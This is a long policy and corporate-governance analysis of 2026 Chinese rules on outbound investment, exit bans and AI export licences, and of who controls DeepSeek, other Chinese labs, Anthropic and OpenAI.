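The State Council issued its outbound investment regulation on 1 June 2026, and it took effect a month later. Until then, separate agencies had regulated Chinese investment abroad under their own rules. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) describes it as the first State Council-level regulation on the subject. The regulation also covers individual residents as investors, creates a security review for investments abroad and increases penalties, according to 兰, 王 and 解 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

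Two of the changes would have affected Manus directly. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) explains that posting technical staff abroad or arranging training there can now legally count as exporting technology, even without a licence or patent transfer. Officials may also review a deal or reorganisation that takes place entirely outside China if it could affect Chinese national security. A start-up that moved its engineers to Singapore today would therefore have to consider the export rules when the engineers left, long before it had a buyer.

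The exit and entry regulation lets officials stop people from leaving China over breaches of technology-trade rules. It sets no maximum length for these bans, whereas a citizen who has used fraudulent travel documents can be banned from leaving for six months to three years (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, in Chinese and English). Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but they can skip this if notification might affect national security. That exception could easily apply to an AI researcher.

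CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for research on export controls, says the regulation provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive. It provides no such basis for the exit approval that Bloomberg described, because it creates no new general requirement to seek approval before leaving the country (宋 and 管, 2026, *841 号令深度解读*). An Alibaba researcher who has broken no rule could still need permission to attend a conference abroad, but the requirement would come from some other, unpublished instruction, which would make a refusal hard to challenge.

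### Would a leading model need an export licence?

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry (2026) published the draft for public comment until 15 November, and the ministries gave no date for a final version. But exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect. This rule covers sales, licences and any change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control, as happened when Meta bought Manus.

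The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and of high-performance agents built for defence or sensitive government work. A commercial lab is more likely to meet the thresholds for restricted technology. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, for the magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

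- training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that it learns in training;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the second threshold. The first threshold, for the number of operations used in training, is also high. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter in use, per token (a word or part of one) in the training text. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. A hypothetical model that used 50 billion parameters for each of 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, less than a tenth of the threshold.

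The ranking criterion would cover the model anyway, since 荣 places it in the world's top ten. However, the model would need no licence, because DeepSeek has already published the weights and the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. DeepSeek might still need a licence to transfer unpublished training methods.

Suppose DeepSeek's next model is just as good but unpublished. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports how the commerce ministry says the rules would treat different ways of taking such a model abroad.

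| What the lab does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a connection to its servers | Outside the export rules |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
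| Sells the technology to a foreign company | An export that needs a licence |

The ministry says it can grant an automatic licence almost as soon as the lab applies. The draft is therefore milder than the limits on foreign access that officials had discussed with labs in July. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, and they may have argued for the exemptions. Even with automatic licences, officials would learn about a release in advance, and they could later make the licences harder to get.

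Some labs would gain less from the exemption for published work. Baidu, for example, has not released the weights of ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. It could still sell access to the model abroad, but it would need a licence to hand over the technology. Labs would also find the ranking test hard to apply, because they can count a model's parameters but cannot know in advance how it will compare with models that rivals have not yet released.

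The draft sets separate thresholds for agents. An agent's planning technology would need a licence if it could break a job into at least 20 linked steps with high accuracy, and its tool-use technology would need one if it could work reliably with at least 200 outside tools. A company like Manus could plausibly reach either threshold. The draft also covers some advanced chip designs and the technology for linking 10,000 or more AI processors.

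The ministry described the revision as routine and said it was not aimed at any country. It cited attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason to control AI that writes malicious code. That is a good reason to control hacking tools, but it does not explain why a model should need a licence merely because it is large or highly ranked. Those criteria make more sense if Beijing wants to keep China's best technology under Chinese control.

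### American money

The Next Web reported that in late April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies told leading AI companies to refuse American capital in their next funding rounds unless they had clearance. The companies included Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, another start-up lab. Beijing has not published this instruction. It would let officials intervene much earlier than they did with Manus, before an American investor could gain a board seat and perhaps start looking for a buyer.

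The instruction probably hurt the labs less than it would have a few years earlier, because Washington had also begun to limit American investment in Chinese AI. Its rules, in force since January 2025, prohibit some investments and require investors to report others. A Chinese founder who wants American money may now have to satisfy both governments. Because both restrict investment, it would be difficult to attribute a fall in American funding to Beijing alone.

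Founders could once get around some restrictions by putting a Singapore or Cayman Islands company at the top of the business, raising dollars through it and later listing it in Hong Kong or New York. Chinese regulators are closing this route too. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes tighter treatment of listings by offshore companies with Chinese businesses, and The Next Web reported that Moonshot and several other start-ups were considering moving their legal home back to the mainland.

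### Do the reasons explain the controls?

According to the *Journal*'s 2025 report, officials worried that travelling researchers would leak secrets, that American companies would buy valuable technology and that foreign authorities would detain executives to gain diplomatic leverage. Bloomberg's later reports suggest that officials also worry that American labs will hire China's best people.

Fear of foreign takeovers is the explanation with the clearest evidence, because Meta bought Manus. But officials can stop a takeover with a security review, without restricting travel. Travel controls matter more if a foreign company hires a start-up's engineers without buying the start-up, since there may be no acquisition to review.

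Fear of leaks is a weaker explanation for the travel restrictions. A researcher who wants to reveal a training method can do it on a video call without leaving China. Chinese labs also publish many of their models, which leaves less to steal. A lab's unpublished knowledge is still valuable, especially what its staff have learned from failed experiments, but a foreign company would get far more of it by employing a researcher for years than by talking to one at a conference.

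Extending the restrictions to families also suggests that officials mainly worry about people leaving for good. A researcher's husband or daughter is unlikely to know how to train a model, but a researcher whose family is in China has a strong reason to return. No official has said this publicly, and Beijing may also fear for the relatives' safety abroad.

The fear of detention has some basis. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at America's request in December 2018, and she did not return to China until September 2021. The 2025 advice fitted this fear because it concerned travel to the United States and its allies. Requiring approval for all foreign travel goes further than the fear justifies, unless officials readily approve trips to other countries.

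It is less clear how many researchers would leave without controls. The migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by The Next Web. The figure includes people from all countries, but it suggests that the United States was becoming less attractive well before the controls spread in 2026. Beijing may reply that losing even a few employees could matter, since Manus had a staff of only 105 and a frontier lab can depend heavily on a few dozen people.

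### Will ambitious people leave sooner?

Exit controls can drive away people who would otherwise have stayed, because they remove the option to leave later. A young researcher might value a career in China at 100 and one that starts abroad immediately at 110, with a 30% chance that five years of work in China will lead to a foreign offer worth 200. Without controls, the researcher does better to stay for now, which is worth 130 on average (70% of 100 plus 30% of 200). If the state will not let experienced researchers leave, staying is worth only 100, so the researcher leaves at once and China loses someone who had a 70% chance of staying for good.

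The controls would work if starting abroad were worth only 90, because the same researcher would stay in either case and the controls would prevent a later departure. The overall effect depends on how many people there are of each kind, which nobody has measured. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

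The Manus decision strengthens the case for leaving early. The founders had already moved to Singapore, but China claimed authority over the company because its research had begun in Beijing. A founder who wants the freedom to sell to an American buyer would do better to leave before writing any code or hiring anyone in China. As Chambers acknowledges, it is unclear how much connection to China puts a company under Chinese authority, so cautious founders may leave sooner than the rules require.

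Most founders will not decide whether to build in China purely for legal reasons. The country has many engineers and customers and, in 2026, investors competing to fund AI. A founder who plans to build a lab in China and list it there loses little from a ban on selling to Meta. The controls most discourage people who want an international career or a quick sale abroad, and some of them might never have started a frontier lab even without the controls.

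### An asset rather than a rival

Officials seem to have intervened against Jack Ma and Xiao Hong for almost opposite reasons. Ant had become powerful in finance, so regulators limited its growth and supervised Ma's surrender of control. They did not appear to mind his long stays abroad. In the Manus case, officials wanted to keep the people and the technology within China's reach. They reversed a sale that would have given Meta control of the company, but their published decision did not fine the company or order Xiao to give up control of it.

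An entrepreneur whom the state sees as a rival can reduce the danger by keeping the business small or handing power to others. Neither helps much if the state sees the founder as an asset, because a researcher is worth keeping to the state even without a large company or a controlling stake. Such a founder can become less valuable, leave early or accept the restrictions. Few ambitious people will choose to become less valuable, so this political risk is more likely to affect where founders build their labs than how large they let the labs grow.

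Being an asset also costs founders and investors money. Suppose Meta would pay $2 billion for a start-up and the best buyer acceptable to Beijing would pay $1.2 billion. A founder with a quarter of the shares would lose $200 million, and the investors would lose in proportion. If investors expect this, they will pay less for their shares when they first invest. State support can offset some of the loss, and Beijing offers its AI labs far more encouragement than it offered Ant in late 2020.

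The state can both favor and restrict the same founder. Liang Wenfeng sat among Xi's guests in February 2025, and within weeks there were reports that his staff had had their passports taken. In September 2026 regulators were investigating DeepSeek over leaked data. None of this has weakened Liang's control of the company. That could change if DeepSeek became as important to banks and government offices as Ant was to consumer lending, because officials would have to worry about what the company could do inside China as well as who might take it abroad.

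## How do Chinese founders keep control of their AI labs?

DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan (roughly $23 billion) in 2026, most of it from outsiders, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls almost every vote. He kept control because his hedge fund paid for the early work and later investors accepted stakes in partnerships that he runs. Founders without that kind of wealth have given up more control.

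### High-Flyer's money

Liang launched DeepSeek in 2023 (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). The lab took no outside venture capital until 2026, and the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for everything with its own money, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). High-Flyer also had suitable computers, having acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors before Washington restricted their sale to China in 2022.

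Self-funding spared Liang the usual bargain with investors. He told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2023 that venture capitalists needed a way to sell their stakes and wanted products quickly, so a lab that put research first would struggle to raise money from them. Self-funding was therefore partly a necessity. It let DeepSeek publish its models and charge very little for them without persuading shareholders. DeepSeek also did not need state investors, whom many private fund managers in China would pay to avoid.

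The arrangement worked only while the lab was cheap to run. 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, cites figures from The Information that put DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure at about 1.2 billion yuan in 2025 and 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026, a rise from 100 million yuan a month to almost 1.6 billion. Revenue over the same seven months was about 475 million yuan. The net loss was only 715 million, presumably because the accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years. DeepSeek had about 300 employees and was advertising for 150 more in a single team. The cost of computing is enough to explain why Liang turned to outsiders in 2026, even if the state applied no pressure.

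### The June round

DeepSeek's first outside round closed in June 2026. 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉* (2026) lists the main contributions, which add up to about 51 billion yuan.

| Investor | Approximate sum, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and affiliates | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 each |
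| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 |

Jiang reports that people had expected the Big Fund, a state chip fund, to lead the round. It is unclear whether Liang turned the fund down or the expectation was wrong.

The outsiders accepted unusually weak terms. Their money went into a partnership that Liang manages, they got no votes in DeepSeek, and they cannot sell for five years. In return, they receive financial information early and get priority to invest in later rounds. The national AI fund was the exception, because it bought its shares in DeepSeek directly and can vote them. 黄 says a few institutions got direct voting shares, but the shareholding figures indicate that Liang controls all but about 0.28% of the company, which is roughly what the national fund's money would have bought.

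Reports disagree about what DeepSeek was worth after the funding round. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, gives about 330 billion yuan, 黄 more than 350 billion and Jiang about 400 billion. Dina, citing Reuters, gives $52 billion to $59 billion. If the national fund paid 0.98 billion yuan for exactly 0.2793% of the company, the company was worth about 351 billion yuan, which favours the middle of the range of estimates. The documents don't name the owner of the 0.2793% stake, so this valuation is an inference.

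The partnership probably did more to keep Liang in charge of DeepSeek than the 20 billion yuan he invested, though Jiang and Dina both present the money as the reason. At a valuation of 351 billion yuan, outsiders bought about 9% of the company. If they had also supplied Liang's 20 billion, they would have bought about 15%, and he would still have kept control. His money saved him from selling another 6% of a company whose value was rising fast, and it may also have reassured the other investors.

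### How the partnership keeps the votes together

In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share the profits but are not allowed to run the business. A managing partner runs it, and may have put in almost no money.

The June investors joined a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, which owns shares in DeepSeek. The partnership's managing partner is a small company, Hangzhou Chengce. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, and Tao Sha owns the other 1%. Because Hangzhou Chengce decides how the partnership votes its DeepSeek shares, Liang controls those votes.

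These details became public in August 2026, when DeepSeek bought shares in the stock-market listing of Unitree, a robot maker, and had to state who controlled DeepSeek. Liang owned 31.0078% of the company directly. He controlled another 68.7129% through Hangzhou Chengli and an older partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en, which is DeepSeek's largest shareholder. Together these stakes gave him 99.7207% of the votes.

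The second round used the same structure. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that 31 investors joined a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. The managing partner is again Hangzhou Chengce. It supplied about 3,400 yuan, or 0.0001% of the new partnership's registered capital of 3.44 billion yuan, but it votes the partnership's DeepSeek stake, which is worth more than 100 billion yuan.

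Tencent's position shows that the investors got a financial interest in DeepSeek but no votes to remove a director. Tencent holds 9.5653% of the new partnership, which amounts to 1.65% of DeepSeek and is worth about 10 billion yuan at the round's valuation. If DeepSeek paid a dividend of 1 billion yuan, Tencent could expect about 16.5 million yuan from this holding.

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's own stake after the second round at about 67.42% and his share of the votes at 99.6%. New shares reduced his voting share from 99.72% to about 82.3%, but he controls another 17.3% through the new partnership. Everyone else together owns about a third of DeepSeek but has less than 0.5% of the votes.

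Liang would have a comfortable majority even without the partnerships. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change the articles, issue new capital or merge, and 67.42% is just enough. The partnerships will matter more if his own stake keeps shrinking.

This arrangement protects a founder from investors but not from the state. Jack Ma controlled Ant through similar partnerships and gave up that control under regulatory supervision in 2023.

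### The October round and the state's 28 billion yuan

Liang suspended fundraising in July after his remarks to investors leaked, and resumed it in August with a target of 50 billion yuan. The round ended at about 105.5 billion yuan (almost $16 billion), which valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* attributes the larger sum to overwhelming demand. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information, attributes it to the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and a wish to hold cash in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. DeepSeek has not confirmed the size of the round, and the company register does not show it.

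State investors supplied about 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round (about 1 billion yuan) and about 27% of its second (about 28 billion yuan). Nearly all of the state money in the first round was 0.98 billion yuan from the national AI fund. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* found that investors in the second round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

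The registered shares make it possible to check the 27%. The table assumes that the partnership supplied the whole round.

| State-linked investor | Share of the second-round partnership | Implied sum, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.1 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.1 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two CICC-linked investors | 1.91% | 2.0 |

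These come to almost 25% of the round. A fund linked to the partly state-owned chipmaker SMIC would raise the total to 26.5%, so the reported 27% looks about right. State investors' share of DeepSeek as a whole is much smaller, at a little under 5% including the national fund's direct holding.

### Is money without votes influence?

DeepSeek's investors, who have no votes, also cannot easily threaten to sell or to stay out of the next funding round. The lock-up prevents them from selling for years, and the lab had more offers than it could accept, so one investor's refusal would hardly have hurt it.

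The state investors matter more for their other business than for their votes. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and sell cloud services to companies and government offices, which makes them possible suppliers and customers. CITIC Securities owns part of the second-round partnership and is preparing DeepSeek for its listing. A lab would think carefully before offending such companies, whether or not they could vote. The national fund's direct stake carries too few votes to change any decision, but a shareholder in a Chinese limited company has a legal right to see its accounts and meeting minutes.

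The investment may also protect Liang, since several large state companies would now lose money if DeepSeek did badly. Ant's history suggests that this protection is limited. The authorities halted Ant's listing in 2020 even though the national pension fund and China Life both held stakes in the company.

It is hard to point to anything DeepSeek has done because of its state shareholders. Beijing would welcome the lab's plan for a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips, but that plan came before the new state money. TechNode reported it a month before publishing *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The state's power over DeepSeek comes mainly from regulators. The Cyberspace Administration was investigating the lab in September without owning any of it. A 5% stake adds little except information and goodwill, though that could change if DeepSeek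 spends the money quickly and needs a third round when private investors are less enthusiastic.

### Unwanted investors

Even with the partnerships in place, demand for DeepSeek shares led some investors who had won an allocation to set up their own investment vehicles and sell stakes in them to other people, who sometimes did the same. According to 黄, who cites the *Financial Times*, these vehicles charged 6% to 15% upfront and took as much as 40% of later profits. One Hong Kong investor received offers of shares through eight channels.

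Someone who puts 100 yuan into a vehicle with a 15% fee has 85 yuan invested. If the shares double, the 85 yuan becomes 170, and a manager who takes 40% of the profit leaves the investor with 136. Holding the shares directly would have left the investor with 200.

Liang has begun to vet some of the final investors himself. The obvious reason is that Chinese regulators want to know who stands behind a company's shareholders when it lists. There is also a political reason. Beijing reportedly found that people linked to rival political families stood to gain from Ant's listing, and a founder who remembers that would not want to find such people among his own investors, hidden behind layers of partnerships.

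### A listing in Shanghai

Liang once said he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek. By July 2026 the company was preparing its accounts for a listing application at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*, citing Bloomberg. It has chosen CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, the technology board where Ant planned to hold half of its 2020 share sale. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026) reported that Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture firm GL Ventures, would be DeepSeek's first chief financial officer. 刘 expects trading to begin in 2027. TechNode adds that DeepSeek planned to restructure first.

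黄 argues that DeepSeek isn't really short of money and that the listing is mostly meant to bring order. It would give investors a market price and a way to sell, and would replace Liang's private agreements with public rules. Founders can keep control under those rules. When Unitree listed in August, its founder, Wang Xingxing, directly owned 21.4% of the company but controlled 65.3% of the votes, according to 宋 (2026), writing for the business site Huxiu. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, Liang's stake would fall from 67.4% to about 61%, still a majority. Keeping control may become harder when the lock-ups end and the partnerships' members want shares in their own names, though giving Liang shares with extra votes would solve that problem.

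A founder who mainly feared the Chinese state would be reluctant to list in Shanghai. Officials can block a listing there up to the last day, as Ma found out, and the company must publish a great deal about itself. But Liang has few alternatives. His investors will eventually want to sell, the US government has restricted American investment in Chinese AI, and trying to list in New York would alarm the Chinese government.

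### Who controls the other labs?

| Lab | Control | Who paid | Legal home and listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 99.6% of the votes | High-Flyer; from 2026 Liang, Tencent, CATL, state firms and others | Mainland China; Shanghai listing planned |
| Moonshot | Its founder, Yang Zhilin, runs it; full voting rights not public | Alibaba, Tencent and venture firms | Offshore parent; unlisted |
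| Zhipu | Founders and allies acting together, with well under half of the votes | Venture firms, platform companies and city governments | Mainland China; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Its founder, Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | Alibaba, Tencent, the games company miHoYo and venture firms | Cayman Islands; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, where a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Alibaba's other businesses | Cayman Islands parent; listed in New York and Hong Kong |
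| Doubao | ByteDance, where Zhang Yiming reportedly has most of the votes | ByteDance's other businesses | Cayman Islands parent; unlisted |

Founders' wealth explains the differences in their control better than politics does. Liang could pay for three years of research and then supply two-fifths of the first funding round. Yang and Yan had to sell large stakes early, often to the platform companies. Alibaba spent about $800 million on roughly 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024, and it also invested in Zhipu and MiniMax. These labs could raise private money without conditions from officials, but doing so made them partly dependent on a company that develops rival models.

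The researchers behind Qwen and Doubao don't control their labs. Their parent companies fund them and deal with regulators, but can also cut their budgets or replace them. Jack Ma, the best-known target of the crackdown, remains a member of the Alibaba Partnership, so he still has some say in the company that owns one of China's leading labs.

Strong founder control does not seem necessary for a high valuation. Jiang reports that in June 2026 Zhipu was worth $95 billion on the stock market, while DeepSeek's funding round valued it at about $59 billion. Moonshot was worth $30 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion. Founder control also does not seem to deter investors, who queued for DeepSeek's shares even though they carry no votes.

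Liang has kept nearly all the votes in DeepSeek and disclosed this in a document filed for a public listing, and state companies then offered him 28 billion yuan. If Beijing punished powerful founders, one would expect AI founders to dilute their control or at least hide it. Beijing evidently tolerates such control in an industry it wants to promote. It may even find it convenient, because officials who want DeepSeek to change course need to persuade only one man, who lives in China.

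### Have founders adapted to political risk?

Writers on Chinese technology often claim that founders have learned from Jack Ma's experience to keep quiet, avoid finance and the media, give their models away or leave the country. Each of these choices also has an ordinary commercial explanation.

Liang's silence fits the claim best. He gave two long interviews before DeepSeek became famous and has said very little in public since. He does not seem to have explained why. His old profession may partly explain it, because quantitative funds in every country are secretive about trading methods that stop making money once other people know them. Liang was also obscure before the crackdown. But DeepSeek now sells a product to the public, which would normally give its founder a reason to seek attention, and the July leak showed how much harm a few candid remarks could do. Political caution probably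 strengthened a habit he already had.

The other founders have not avoided publicity as Liang has. Zhipu and MiniMax published long prospectuses to go public, and their leaders speak at conferences. Zhang Yiming withdrew from public view only after he had built ByteDance. Liang avoids journalists more than officials, and television cameras filmed him among Xi Jinping's guests in February 2025.

The claim about finance and media is weaker. Liang made his fortune in finance, and High-Flyer kept trading while he built DeepSeek, even after regulators cracked down on quantitative funds in early 2024. That February, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred Lingjun, a rival of High-Flyer, from trading for three days. ByteDance is a media company, and MiniMax sells video generators and an app for talking to invented characters. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's focus is narrow because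 he cares only about making models more intelligent. A small lab also has a good business reason to stay out of markets where ByteDance and Tencent already have hundreds of millions of users. Political risk may have had more influence earlier, when people were deciding what kind of company to start. New companies became less like the big platforms after the 2021 guidelines, and some people who would have founded a payments firm in 2019 may have chosen AI instead.

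Publishing a model's weights might make a founder safer, because the lab looks generous and patriotic and nobody can accuse it of hoarding a vital technology. Liang gave different reasons to 36Kr in 2024. He argued that a closed model gives only a short lead, that a lab's real advantage is its people, and that researchers enjoy having others build on their work. Publishing weights also brings a little-known lab users abroad without a sales force, and Alibaba hopes that companies using Qwen will rent its cloud servers.

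Fear of the state does not seem to be the main reason Chinese labs publish their models. ByteDance should feel that fear most, since regulators have shut down one of its apps and the state has a director at its main Chinese subsidiary, yet it keeps its main Doubao models closed. Meta in America and Mistral in France published weights without any comparable fear of their governments. Publishing can also attract political trouble, as the July talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models showed. The October 2026 draft export rules, which exempt technology that is already public, do give labs a political reason to publish, but by then DeepSeek and Alibaba had been publishing models for about three years.

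Manus is the obvious example of a company that moved abroad. It said it cut its Chinese staff in 2025 for operating efficiency, and it had other commercial reasons to prefer Singapore. Its agent relied on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, and its American investors had to worry about US rules on Chinese AI. The American government may have pushed Manus out of China as much as the Chinese government did. None of the six labs in the table has moved abroad. MiniMax kept its headquarters in Shanghai even though it earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025.

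This comparison includes only founders who built large labs in China, so it leaves out anyone whom political risk deterred. Among those who stayed, the more common response has been to move closer to the state. Zhipu took money from three cities, and DeepSeek accepted state telecoms companies as investors and chose a state-backed broker to list it in Shanghai. These were sensible commercial decisions in a country where the state controls much of the available money and the biggest customers. DeepSeek's decisions also make it harder for Liang to claim, as he could until early 2026, that the company owes nothing to anyone outside his hedge fund.

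## How much power do founders hold in Western AI labs?

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can each decide almost anything that their companies put to a shareholder vote, as Liang Wenfeng can at DeepSeek. Anthropic's seven founders together hold a narrow majority of the votes, but a separate trust chooses most of the board. Sam Altman has no voting majority at OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, works for its parent company. Founders can also draw power from the support of staff and investors. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days because both groups wanted him back.

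### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total, and Anthropic (2026) announced its closing the next day. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

The buyers got a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company listed, describes five classes of shares.

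| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
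| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit, but the law does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this gap as the reason for creating the trust of that name. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

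The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and neither the founders nor the public can vote on its choices. All shareholders with general votes elect the other three directors. If every Class A shareholder opposed the founders' candidate, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

However, at least four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. If they don't, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If 70% of Class A votes went to one candidate, so would 70% of the founders' votes, and the ordinary shareholders would have decided the election.

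Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a merger needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. Four of the seven directors must vote for it. The trust's four directors can therefore block a merger if they all oppose it, but the three directors elected by the founders need only one of those four to vote with them to approve it. The founders' 50.1% of the shareholder vote then decides the result, so they can refuse any sale even if a hostile buyer acquires every Class A share.

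An empty board seat could upset this balance. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If both are still true, the three founder-elected directors could tie with the trust's remaining three and win with Amodei's deciding vote.

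The control that Anthropic's founders hold does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. After those gifts, the seven would own less than 2% of Anthropic but still have 50.1% of the general vote. Their special share lapses only after the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can decide how to vote, so if only three remained, two could control the vote.

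Anthropic's trust has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to run the company once enough founders have left. Until then, he thinks the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some issues.

This is a significant change because outside investors could previously end the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The people most able to overrule the trustees now work at Anthropic. They may care more about its mission than a pension fund would, but many also own valuable shares, so they are not neutral in a dispute between safety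 and profit.

The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It has influence through the directors it appoints, who could dismiss Amodei. It is less clear that they could block a particular model's release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on such a decision.

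### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had even greater formal power over their chief executive, Sam Altman. They sat on the board of a non-profit that controlled the commercial business, and their legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Altman owned no shares. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. Microsoft then offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return.

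Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him. Many employees admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal power to refuse, but they risked losing almost everyone who made the company valuable. Four days after the dismissal, they agreed to bring Altman back. Most of those who had voted against him left the board.

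Accounts of why Altman was dismissed still differ. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that safety concerns played a part, and that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. Altman won without a vote of his own because he could threaten to take the staff with him, and Microsoft made that threat credible by offering them salaries and computing power. A founder whom employees disliked, or who had no rich company to go to, would probably have lost.

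Anthropic's trust may face the same difficulty, since its directors can dismiss a founder but cannot make researchers stay. Amodei would be in a stronger position than Altman was, because the founders could vote to keep him on the board.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety standards. Otherwise, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it.

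The committee's independence is hard to judge. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, which could make its directors reluctant to oppose him. They also know that most of the directors who fired him in 2023 lost their seats.

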